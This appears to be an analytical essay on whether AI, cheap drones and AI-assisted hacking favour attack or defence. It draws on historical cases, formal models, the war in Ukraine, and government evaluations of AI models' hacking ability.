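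In June 1967, striking first offered a real advantage. Egypt had moved troops into Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel had called up its reserves, which its economy could not spare for long. Egypt's aircraft stood in the open on a few airfields, and Israel had even fewer bases. On the morning of 5 June, shortly after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed, Israel sent nearly all of its roughly 200 combat aircraft against the Egyptian airfields. They destroyed about 300 aircraft that day, most of them on the ground. Van Evera notes that Egypt had also made its army vulnerable by rushing troops into poorly prepared positions in Sinai. Israeli forces reached the Suez Canal within four days.

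Vulnerable airfields made it dangerous for Israel and Egypt to wait once war seemed likely, though they did not cause the dispute. The remedy was also cheap. Egypt and many other countries soon built concrete shelters for their aircraft, which made similar planes harder to destroy on the ground. A government may also decide against striking first even when its generals see an advantage in it. In October 1973, with a few hours' warning of an Egyptian and Syrian attack, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, refused a request for a preemptive air strike, largely because Israel would need American support.

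### Technology and the way armies use it

Critics have asked whether technology has an offence-defence balance at all, since the same aircraft could be easy or hard targets depending on where they were parked. Jack Levy reviewed the literature in 1984 and found that writers had used the term for the ease of taking territory, the character of weapons, the resources needed to attack relative to defending, and the reward for striking first. He concluded that the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical analysis.

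Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, adds that writers often confuse the balance between attack and defence with the balance of power between states. Many say that tanks favoured attackers in the 1930s, but in the 1970s and 1980s analysts thought defenders had the advantage on the border between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, where both sides had thousands of tanks. Germany did well in 1940 because it had learned to use tanks before its rivals did, and it might have done equally well if they had attacked first. The same confusion could easily arise over AI. A country that had AI-assisted planning years before its rival would win more often whether it was attacking or defending.

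A common rule of thumb is that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders. Lieber tested this rule in *War and the Engineers* (2005) against railways, rifles and artillery, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that technology had rarely decided which side had the advantage. Railways fit the rule poorly because they made armies more mobile but helped defenders in 1914.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that how armies use their weapons matters more than which weapons they have. In March 1918 German troops broke through the British lines and advanced about 40 miles in two weeks. They had few tanks, and most of their weapons were similar to those the British had used on the Somme in 1916, when the British gained only a few miles. The Germans succeeded with a short, intense bombardment and small groups of infantry who slipped between strongpoints. Biddle argued that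 better weapons are mainly effective against armies that fail to disperse, take cover and keep reserves behind the front.

Defenders of the theory have tried to make it more precise. Glaser and Kaufmann propose measuring the balance for a particular pair of states, assuming each uses its weapons as well as it can. Their approach answers much of Levy's complaint and some of Biddle's. But as Fearon points out, it also means giving up the idea of a single balance for a whole era, which scholars need to compare one century with another.

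Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, offers a more modest version of the theory, in which states have various political reasons for rivalry, and technology and geography affect whether those states think war is worthwhile. This fits the 1967 war well. It also makes the theory hard to test, since in every war, by definition, at least one side thought its prospects were good enough to fight.

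### When a strong offence deters

Fearon's draft contains the most surprising evidence against the usual view. He infers the balance between offence and defence from how wars were fought, taking long wars of attrition as a sign that defence had the advantage and short wars with decisive battles as a sign that offence did. By this measure, offence was stronger in the century after Napoleon than in the century and a half before the French Revolution, yet the great powers fought less in the later period.

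| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power | 32 (0.22 a year) | 18 (0.18 a year) |
| Wars with great powers on both sides | 20 (0.14 a year) | 4 (0.04 a year) |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | 0.8 years |
| Average great-power battle deaths in those wars | 152,070 | 38,620 |

Military historians broadly agree that, before Napoleon, improved fortresses forced armies into one siege after another. Frederick the Great wrote that the most a prince could expect from great success was a small frontier town or some territory that would not repay its cost. A king could fight such a war with little risk to his throne. After Napoleon, losing one or two battles could leave a state with an enemy army in its capital.

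Fearon argues that this made rulers more cautious, and illustrates the point with a state that values a share *x* of its region's territory at √*x*. Such a state cares more about losing its last province than about gaining one more. If war brings total victory or elimination with equal probability, its expected value is 0.5, the same as having 25% of the territory for certain. If victory, elimination and a stalemate that leaves the state with half are all equally likely, the expected value rises to 0.57, the same as having 32% for certain. Two such states would accept any peaceful division between 25% and 75% in the first case, but only between 32% and 68% in the second, so making stalemate impossible leaves more room for a deal.

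The fate of defeated rulers fits this account. Fearon found no great-power monarch between 1648 and the French Revolution who lost the throne because of a war. Fearon cites a study by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and two colleagues in which 29.5% of governments that lost a war between 1815 and 1975 fell violently during it or within three years. Among losers that had started the war, the figure was 44%. Fearon attributes the greater danger of defeat partly to the Revolution, which obliged monarchs to justify their wars to their subjects, so technology was not the only cause.

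Van Evera accepts that Fearon's argument is logically sound but replies that very few policymakers in history saw a strong offence as a reason for caution. This is a fair challenge, though a ruler who avoids a war has little reason to record why. The two also disagree about the peaceful decades after 1815. Van Evera says that defence regained the advantage because governments disbanded their mass armies. Fearon replies that governments still knew how to raise such armies, and that small standing forces would have made a sudden build-up more rewarding. Those decades support the theory if one judges by the armies governments had, but count against it if one judges by the armies they could have raised.

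Fearon accepts some evidence for the usual view. Distance favours defenders, and of the 67 wars between states since 1815 in one standard data set, 59 were between states that shared a border or had less than 150 miles of water between them. Nuclear weapons have also coincided with peace among the major powers. But neighbours have more to quarrel about, and wars between great powers had been growing rarer for centuries before 1945.

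The two effects can also operate at different times. Fearon suggests that fear of total defeat helped keep the peace from 1890 to 1914, while belief in the advantage of striking first pushed governments towards war once the July crisis began. If this is right, a long peace is weak evidence that the next crisis will be safe.

### Statistical tests

Statistical studies have not settled whether offensive technology causes war. In *Attack and Conquer?*, Adams (2003) examined great powers and nuclear states from 1800 to 1997, asking whether the technology of the time favoured offence, defence or deterrence. Deterrence means that states can punish an attack even if they cannot stop it. Adams found that technology significantly predicted both attack and conquest.

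*Offense-Defense Theory* (Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney, 2005), by contrast, cast doubt on the theory. It modelled the number of wars and lesser military disputes across the whole international system, instead of attacks among a small group of powerful states, and indicated that other theories of international relations explained an important part of the pattern. The two findings may be compatible. A weapon that matters a great deal between France and Germany may have no bearing on most of the world's border disputes, and a count of all conflicts would then hide its effect.

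In *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, Nilsson (2012) tested the theory's predictions about how long wars last against data on wars from 1817 to 1992, and the evidence contradicted them. Nilsson infers that a strong offence should cause less fear and less arms racing than the theory's supporters assume. The result also raises a problem for Fearon, who uses the length of wars to measure the balance, and for the model of Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in which a stronger offence makes wars shorter.

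All such tests have too few independent cases. Van Evera counts only six phases in the European balance after 1789. Even two hundred years of data on many countries will therefore contain only a handful of shifts, each of which coincided with other large changes in European politics.

### Applying the record to AI

History gives more reason to worry about what leaders will believe about AI than about any fixed tendency of the technology to favour attack. Leaders have often overrated attack, as the examples in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* show, though some who expected a quick victory were right, as Israel's leaders were in 1967. In the late 1930s, Britain, France and the Soviet Union instead underestimated how well Germany could attack, which made them slower to unite against it.

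Early judgements about AI weapons deserve particular suspicion. Hammes (2021) observes in *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again* that advocates of new military technologies did not really know what effect the technologies would have until someone used them in open war. Hammes also distinguishes an attacker's temporary gain from an advantage that lasts throughout a war. A government could easily confuse the two if its only evidence came from exercises and simulations.

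A probability of war taken from these data should not be applied to nuclear-armed rivals. Most of the cases concern armies trying to take territory, whereas the gravest worry about AI is that it might let one state destroy another's means of retaliation. Fearon's reason for hope, that rulers hesitate to gamble with their own survival, is also weaker here, because a government that believed AI had located nearly all of its rival's missiles might not think an attack put its survival at risk.

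The nearest precedent is the early Cold War, when the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union with much less fear of nuclear retaliation than it had later. According to Van Evera, Americans discussed preventive war between 1949 and 1954 but seldom seriously. This is encouraging, but it shows restraint by only one government, and the Soviet Union was still acquiring a secure deterrent at the time. No nuclear power has yet lost a secure deterrent because of a rival's technology.

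## Do cheap autonomous weapons favour attack or defence?

AI could greatly increase the number of weapons a military can use at once. A remotely piloted drone needs an operator for the whole flight, so an army with a thousand operators can fly about a thousand drones at a time. If software did most of the flying, one operator could direct dozens, and the main limit would be how many drones factories could build. Even if a rival did the same, the effects may not cancel out, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*

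### When both sides have more weapons

Many writers treat the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, they assume that $6 million would just beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop this assumption. They start from a contest success function, *F*(*A*, *D*), which gives the success an attacker can expect if it invests *A* and the defender invests *D*. Success might mean territory captured or ships sunk, and either side's investment might be in dollars, divisions or drones. From this function they derive a measure called the ratio-for-success:

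*R* = *D* / (the smallest *A* for which *F*(*A*, *D*) reaches a set level of success)

The higher *R* is, the easier it is to attack. If an attacker must invest three times as much as the defender, *R* is one third. Because *R* depends on *D*, the balance can shift as both sides grow, even if the weapons stay the same.

Their model of a ground invasion divides the front into points where the attacker might strike. Beyond a certain number, extra troops at a point don't help either side. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker fills as many points as it can. In their example there are ten points, each with room for one unit of troops per side, and an attacker loses two units for every defending unit it meets. If each side has one unit, the defender has 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses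 0.2 units and gets 0.8 through. The table applies their formula to larger forces.

| Defender's units | Units that break through if the attacker has the same number | Units the attacker needs to get one unit through | Ratio-for-success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0 | No number is enough | 0 |

At low force levels, the defender's line is full of gaps, and a larger attacking force can push more troops through them. As force levels rise, the gaps fill. Once the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker needs a full unit to overcome it at any one point, which is the most the attacker can fit there.

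The same pattern appears in their model of undiscovered software flaws. The attacker and defender search the same program at random, and a flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found and patched it. If a program has *N* flaws and the two sides find *A* and *D* of them, the attacker can expect *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws. With ten flaws, that is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, and 0 if each finds all ten. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts that AI hacking will help attackers at first and defenders later.

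Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever a fully defended point is safe, the defender can eventually cover every point, and the attacker can find gaps until then. The effect remained when they allowed for reinforcements, more realistic casualties or diminishing returns from searching. It also appeared in a far more complicated model of ground combat that Stephen Biddle and colleagues built in 1991.

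The result holds only if the number of points open to attack stays fixed. If longer-ranged weapons let the attacker choose among twenty points instead of ten, five units on each side would no longer produce a stalemate, and 2.5 units would break through. Drones can add targets as well as weapons, because they can reach depots, airfields and power stations that an army at the front could not. The defender may therefore fill the gaps at the front but leave much larger ones behind it.

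### Why swarms may differ from missiles

Garfinkel and Dafoe do not expect missile defence to follow the same pattern. Suppose a warship fires *D* interceptors at *A* incoming missiles, sharing them out evenly. Each interceptor stops its missile with probability *P*, and each missile that gets past hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*)

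If *P* is 0.7 and *Q* is 0.8, ten missiles against twenty interceptors produce 0.72 hits on average, and a hundred missiles against two hundred interceptors produce 7.2. The defender stops the same proportion of missiles in both attacks, but a ship that might survive the first would probably sink in the second. To prevent this, the defender would have to fill every possible path to the ship with interceptors, and they would probably get in one another's way or destroy each other.

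Drones defending a target might be able to hover around it, coordinate their positions and attack several intruders one after another. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think it plausible, though far from certain, that very large swarms would favour the defender. Their argument assumes that drones are the main defence against other drones, but guns or lasers could turn out to matter more. In a shorter essay, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they imagine a race that ends in swarms of billions. Even if defenders would win at that scale, rivals might spend many years with smaller swarms, which favour attackers.

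### Quantity against quality

A side with many cheap weapons may also face one with fewer, better weapons. The RAND study *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) examines this as one of its four competitions. It concludes that AI could give quantity a significant edge, and illustrates the point with a law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War.

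Lanchester's square law applies when every weapon on each side can fire at any weapon on the other. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of weapons on the two sides, and *a* and *b* the rates at which a single weapon on each side destroys enemy weapons. The first side loses *by* weapons per unit of time and the second loses *ax*, so *ax*² − *by*² stays constant throughout the battle. A force's strength is therefore its weapons' effectiveness multiplied by the *square* of their number. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also has more weapons that the enemy must destroy.

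ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes a RAND example in which 300 jets, each nine times as effective as a drone, fight 950 drones. A side's strength is the effectiveness of each aircraft multiplied by the square of their number, so the jets have 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have 950², or 902,500. The drones win with about 304 left. The nine-to-one figure comes from a comparison of the German Me 262 jet with the American P-51D Mustang in 1945, and the researchers suspect it is about the largest quality advantage a side could have over a capable rival.

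The study estimates that a robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20. At those prices, 950 drones would cost about as much as 202 J-20s, so the side with more aircraft would not necessarily spend more. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, named after an old forecast that fighters would keep getting more expensive, finds that autonomous aircraft could be a cheaper alternative but warns that their costs may grow too.

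The law's result also depends on whether the drones arrive together. If the 950 came in two equal waves, the jets would defeat both and about 200 jets would survive. Slow drones with short ranges and jammed radios could easily end up attacking in separate waves.

The square law doesn't inherently favour attack or defence, because either side could own the drones. But it shows how surprise can help when a battle depends on numbers. The two forces in the example would be evenly matched at 900 drones, so a surprise raid that destroyed 51 on the ground would let the jets win. The owner can guard against this by scattering the drones, which is easier if they don't need a runway. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of findings by RAND researchers, suggests exploring uncrewed aircraft of this kind.

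Timing matters even more when weapons arrive in a single burst. Erik Davis's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (2025) uses Lanchester's laws and the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer, to explain the effect of cheap drones. Hughes's basic model calculates how many ships a fleet loses by subtracting the missiles it intercepts from those fired at it, then dividing by the number of hits needed to sink a ship. Suppose two fleets have ten ships each, and every ship can fire four missiles, intercept two and sinks after two hits. If both fleets fire together, twenty missiles get through on each side and all twenty ships sink. If one fleet fires first, it sinks the other and loses nothing. If every ship could intercept three missiles, a first strike would sink only five ships, but the surviving five could not get a missile through in reply. If every ship could intercept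 four, neither fleet could sink any ships, so firing first would bring no advantage.

The RAND study's other findings give less reason to expect AI to favour attackers:

- **Hiding and finding.** AI will combine data from many sensors faster than people can, but it can also direct decoys and fake radio traffic. The researchers expect neither hiders nor finders to win outright.
- **Command.** Senior officers should still set objectives and let local units decide how to achieve them, because units at the front know things that headquarters doesn't, and vice versa.
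- **Cyber operations.** Defenders should benefit in the long term, especially if AI writes software with fewer flaws, although the AI systems guarding a network also give attackers something new to compromise.

The researchers also warn the United States not to plan on an unassailable lead in AI, because they expect its rivals to adapt.

### What drones have done to the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of cheap drones in large numbers, and so far they have made it very hard to advance. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a front of more than 700 miles, with a belt roughly 10 to 20 miles wide on either side in which drones search for and attack anything that moves. One group of Ukrainian soldiers took four hours to walk a kilometre. Neither army can assemble a large ground force without the other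 seeing it and opening fire. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov estimates that drones were responsible for about 95% of battlefield strikes by September 2026.

In many places, Ukraine has fewer than ten soldiers per mile. A line that thin would be full of gaps in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but the soldiers serve mainly as spotters for drone operators further back. In the model, the defender also spreads its forces before knowing where the attack will come. But drones can gather at the threatened point within minutes, much as railways brought reinforcements to defenders in 1914.

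Drone numbers in the war in Ukraine are closer to saturation than expected. Ukraine had no real drone industry in early 2022. NPR reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy expects the country to make 10 million drones in 2026, and that Russia may make more than 7 million. This fits the prediction that large numbers of drones on both sides eventually help the defender.

Drones have deepened the stalemate, but they are only part of the explanation for it. The front had largely stopped moving by the end of 2022, before either side had drones on this scale, and minefields and artillery did much to halt Ukraine's counter-offensive in the summer of 2023. Both armies also had years to adapt while the front held, so the war is weak evidence of what a surprise attack by millions of drones would do to an army that had never faced them.

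A strong defence has not stopped Russia from attacking either. The Bulgarian news report *Задава се нов рекорд* (2026) cites an estimate by Ukraine's general staff that Ukrainian forces killed or disabled more than 60,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026, up from just under 55,000 in October, the previous monthly record. According to the analyst Clément Molin, cited in the same report, most Russian deaths occur within five kilometres of the front. He says that small drones attack columns and concentrations of troops up to about 30 kilometres away, and that fixed-wing drones attack trucks, trains, ammunition depots and bases beyond that.

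### Ships, airfields and other distant targets

Drones have been much more useful for attack away from the front. Ukraine, which had almost no navy, sank several Russian warships with explosive sea drones in early 2024. By then Russia had moved much of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports further east. In December 2025 Ukraine's security service said its underwater drones had disabled a submarine in the harbour at Novorossiysk, which Russia denied. A warship is a small, expensive target that attackers can approach from many directions, so it resembles the ship in the missile example more than a stretch of front line. These attacks also helped Ukraine defend itself by keeping Russian ships away from its coast and its grain exports.

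*Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone with a range of 1,600 kilometres. No country has enough guns or interceptors to protect every refinery, railway junction and power station that such a drone could reach.

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran in 2026 showed the same weakness in a much richer military. In *خسارة حرب المستقبل* ("Losing the War of the Future"), Scharre (2026) reports that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region over 39 days. Iranian attacks destroyed or damaged at least eight American aircraft, including a $300 million E-3 radar plane from a fleet that now numbers only 15. Missiles rather than drones destroyed the E-3, so its loss is not direct evidence of what cheap drones can do, but it shows how much an attacker can gain by hitting a few valuable aircraft on the ground.

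Aircraft parked in the open made it tempting to strike first in 1967, and cheap drones could bring that temptation back for states that cannot afford a modern air force. States can still reduce it by putting their aircraft in shelters. Drones are less tempting targets than aircraft because their owners can hide them in sheds and trucks. More than 13,000 US strikes did not stop Iran's attacks. Although drones can make airfields more vulnerable, they can also make retaliation more certain, and a state has less to gain from a surprise attack if it expects its rival's drones to survive in large numbers.

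### How autonomous the drones are

Most of this evidence concerns drones that people still direct. In *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2024) reported that most drones in Ukraine were remotely piloted and that jamming caused very high losses. Scharre watched a Ukrainian developer demonstrate a partial solution. After the pilot locked the drone onto a target and let go of the controls, simple software kept the same pixels in the centre of the image until the drone hit.

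Ukrainian forces now use such systems widely. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, describes drones that continue to a target chosen by a person even after losing contact with their operator. Some also navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite maps. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, said that a human still largely controlled every system on the battlefield. According to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one reason for caution is that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could develop an error on the way and endanger civilians or its own side.

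Kryzhanivska reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. So far, though, the war has tested cheap drones more thoroughly than autonomous ones.

Greater autonomy would allow larger attacks, because each operator could direct more drones and jamming the radio link would no longer stop them. At the front this would help both sides, and the defender would probably keep its advantage. Targets far behind the front could be worse affected, because jamming is among the cheapest ways to protect many sites there at once and there are too few defensive drones to replace it.

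### If fewer soldiers die

Critics of autonomous weapons have long worried that governments will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. Fearon's condition for a peaceful bargain shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, moving first raised a state's chance of winning by 0.2, but a deal was possible because the two states' losses from fighting, 0.15 each, added up to more than that. If robots reduced those losses to 0.08 each, the total would be only 0.16 and no deal would hold, even though the advantage of moving first had not changed.

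RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, modelled a confrontation between two major powers over a third country and found that autonomous weapons could make war more likely by improving a state's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, and each would add only slightly to the incentive to use force. The dissertation also tested whether robots would change Russian public support for a military intervention. It found no significant effect, and moral arguments influenced support most.

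That result covers one country and one imagined intervention. Democracies may differ, because their leaders have more to fear from voters when soldiers die. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American operations in Libya, which included drone strikes, did not amount to "hostilities" requiring approval from Congress, partly because they put so few Americans at risk. A Hoover Institution series on uncrewed weapons argues that analysts pay too little attention to how these systems help states manage the political and economic costs of long wars. That help would make a war easier to continue as well as to start.

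Losing a machine rather than a person can also make it easier for a state to avoid escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike shortly before it was due, saying that the expected 150 deaths would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Holding back would have been much harder for him if the aircraft had carried a crew.

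The war in Ukraine offers little evidence that robots make wars between capable armies less bloody. Drones have kept many operators away from the front, but they have also killed soldiers in enormous numbers. A government might still start a war because it expected to lose mostly machines rather than soldiers, and learn that it was wrong only after the fighting began.

Replacing soldiers with machines does little to make a direct attack attractive to nuclear-armed rivals, because the soldiers who would die in the first battles are a small part of the harm a war could do. A limited war over a third country is more worrying. Either side might join in because it expected few of its soldiers to die, and a state that is losing a conventional war has less to lose by using nuclear weapons first.

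## Does AI-driven hacking reward the first attacker?

A drone can be stored for years and still work, but a secret way into a rival's computers may stop working overnight if someone installs an update, replaces a machine or notices an odd entry in the records. The attacker then has to start again. This gives states a reason to attack early, largely regardless of whether attackers or defenders usually win. A military could block 99 out of 100 intrusions and still suffer badly if the one that succeeded switched off its radars at the start of a war.

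### Weapons that expire

An attack on a well-protected network usually needs an unrepaired flaw and a foothold gained in advance. Using either tends to reveal it. Stuxnet, the software that the United States and Israel apparently used to sabotage Iran's uranium centrifuges, relied on four flaws unknown to Microsoft. After researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010, Microsoft repaired all four flaws.

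Suppose a government has secret access to its rival's air defences. It would lose 40 units in a war if the access still worked and 80 if it did not. The government puts the chance of war in the coming month at *P*. If war comes, the chance that the rival will already have closed the access is *q*. The expected loss is 40 from attacking now and *P* × (40 + 40*q*) from waiting. Attacking now is therefore better when *P* exceeds 1/(1 + *q*).

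| Chance of losing the access before war (*q*) | Chance of war above which attacking now is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 100% | 50% |

In this example, the costs are the same whether or not the rival moves first. The temptation to attack comes entirely from the risk of losing access.

In peacetime, an attacker who waits may run a fairly small risk of losing a secret software flaw or a foothold in a network. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied about 200 secret flaws for RAND in 2017 and found that they lasted 6.9 years on average. In a typical year, outsiders discovered only about 6% of a stockpile. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently to disrupt them in a future conflict. The risk is higher in a crisis, because defenders look harder, change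 passwords and disconnect machines just when the attacker most wants its access to last.

AI could increase or reduce the pressure to attack first. Defenders who use it to search their own networks will find intruders sooner, which raises *q* and makes any remaining access more tempting to use. But if AI lets attackers replace lost access within hours, they have less reason to hurry. Attackers will probably be able to do this quickly on ordinary office networks but only slowly on the isolated military networks that matter most in a crisis.

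Secrecy adds to the danger, because a government cannot prove that it has access to a rival's radars without prompting the rival to cut off that access. The rival has to guess whether its radars are compromised, and may be far too confident or far too frightened. It may also blame the wrong country for an intrusion. In February 1998, as the United States prepared for possible air strikes on Iraq, American officials suspected Iraq of breaking into Pentagon computers. Investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had coached them.

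States have nonetheless hacked one another for decades without going to war over it. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which Jervis wrote with Jason Healey, argues that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In calmer times, they can ease tensions by giving governments a way to act short of war. When war seems close, they may add to tensions, because hacking is most useful as part of a surprise attack.

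Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that such an attack can help the attacker, but that the benefit can fade quickly. About an hour before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's military used. Ukrainian forces switched to other means of communication, and later cyberattacks had little visible effect on the front. The United States has also combined hacking with surprise attacks. According to Trinkunas and Lin, it has acknowledged using cyber capabilities in its 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities and against Venezuela in January 2026.

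### Why dependence on networks tempts both sides

Surprise matters more if the victim cannot fight without its computers. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, Schneider (2016) argues that digital technology makes a military both more capable and more vulnerable, which she calls the capability-vulnerability paradox. One of her examples is the SA-3, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The original version, which used an analogue radar, had an advertised 0.5 probability of destroying its target. A digital upgrade raised the advertised figure to between 0.72 and 0.99, but also connected the radar to networks that an enemy might enter. Because the new radar needs less skill to operate, its crew may also be worse at noticing deception. In 2007, Syrian air defences did not react when Israeli aircraft entered the country, and later reports suggested that a cyberattack had shut the defences down.

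Schneider distinguishes militaries that use networks to fight better from those that cannot fight without them. When a military cannot fight without its networks, both sides have reason to attack early in a crisis. A weaker rival knows it will probably lose unless it cripples the networks at the start. The stronger state knows this too, and may attack while its networks still work. Schneider compares this to the spread of oil-fuelled engines, which made Japan's navy more powerful but left it dependent on imported oil. An American embargo then helped persuade Japan to attack Pearl Harbor.

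Backups could help meet Fearon's condition for a peaceful bargain. Suppose the stronger state wins a war with probability 0.9 if it moves first, while its networks still work, and 0.5 if its rival moves first and disables them. The advantage of moving first is 0.4, which exceeds the combined war costs of 0.3 in the earlier example, so no bargain holds. Now suppose the state keeps manual equipment and spends time training with it, which slightly lowers its peak performance. It wins with probability 0.85 if it moves first and 0.7 if it doesn't. The advantage falls to 0.15, which is less than the combined war costs, so a bargain becomes possible.

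Schneider recommends this kind of trade, while admitting that old equipment and paper procedures are expensive and look like a needless handicap. A US Navy team broke into the F-35 fighter's maintenance system unnoticed, and Schneider warns that an attack on that system could ground the whole fleet if there were no manual substitute. AI may make the problem worse, because a staff that lets software do its planning will gradually forget how to plan. In later work, Schneider concludes that greater centralisation and dependence on data could push states further towards instability.

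The argument is more convincing for the weaker side than for the stronger one. The stronger state can bomb a missile battery, but it may not know where the hackers are, and their code may already be inside its networks, so attacking first could set off the cyberattack it hoped to prevent.

### What Stuxnet cost

Schneider assumed in 2016 that attackers had the advantage in cyberspace, as did most experts at the time. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University rejected that assumption a few months later in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. She argues that the balance between attack and defence is meaningful only for particular operations between particular adversaries. For each side, she would subtract the operation's cost from its benefit, then compare the two results.

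Slayton accepts that complex software gives attackers an advantage, because it contains more flaws than anyone can find and fix. But well-run organisations can check their software before using it, scan for weaknesses and install updates promptly. In her view, most successful attacks up to that time had exploited poor management and pursued fairly simple goals, such as copying files.

Physical sabotage is much harder. To damage Iran's centrifuges, the makers of Stuxnet had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. People seldom store such knowledge on a computer, so gathering it required traditional spying, which is expensive and risky. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it delayed the Iranian nuclear programme by less than three months. Most of the cost on both sides was for skilled labour rather than technology.

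If Slayton is right about labour, AI will change the calculation greatly, because it makes some of that labour very cheap. It should reduce the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of learning how a particular machine behaves, which may still require a spy on site. It should also help the defenders' administrators, if their organisations allow it.

Her analysis applies less directly to surprise attack. She also notes that both sides valued Iran's nuclear programme at far more than they spent attacking or defending it, so a high cost may not deter a determined government. Stuxnet had to damage machinery secretly over many months. Blinding a radar for an hour while bombers pass is a simpler goal, and an attacker might accept a high cost to achieve it. An operation can therefore cost the attacker more than the defender and still give a large advantage to whoever moves first.

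### How well AI can hack

On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It describes a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took control of the target systems without human help in every run that finished. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

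| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords.

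These conditions matter for war because a state preparing a surprise attack may have to stay hidden in a closely watched network for months. Zero Energy did not test whether a model could do that. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the results did not show that AI could evade a capable security team, and that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

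AI models have quickly become better at hacking. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had become the first to complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

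Tests on real products show that some targets are still too hard for AI models. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the hardest category. Military systems may well be at least as difficult, although old weapons often run old software that nobody has examined closely for years.

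Attackers outside the laboratory have so far used AI for less impressive work. In November 2026 the NCSC described several incidents since September in which attackers used autonomous tools to break into organisations and disrupt their operations. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers exploited simple weaknesses that organisations had left in place, and did not need new flaws. The NCSC warned that AI could find in minutes weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for years.

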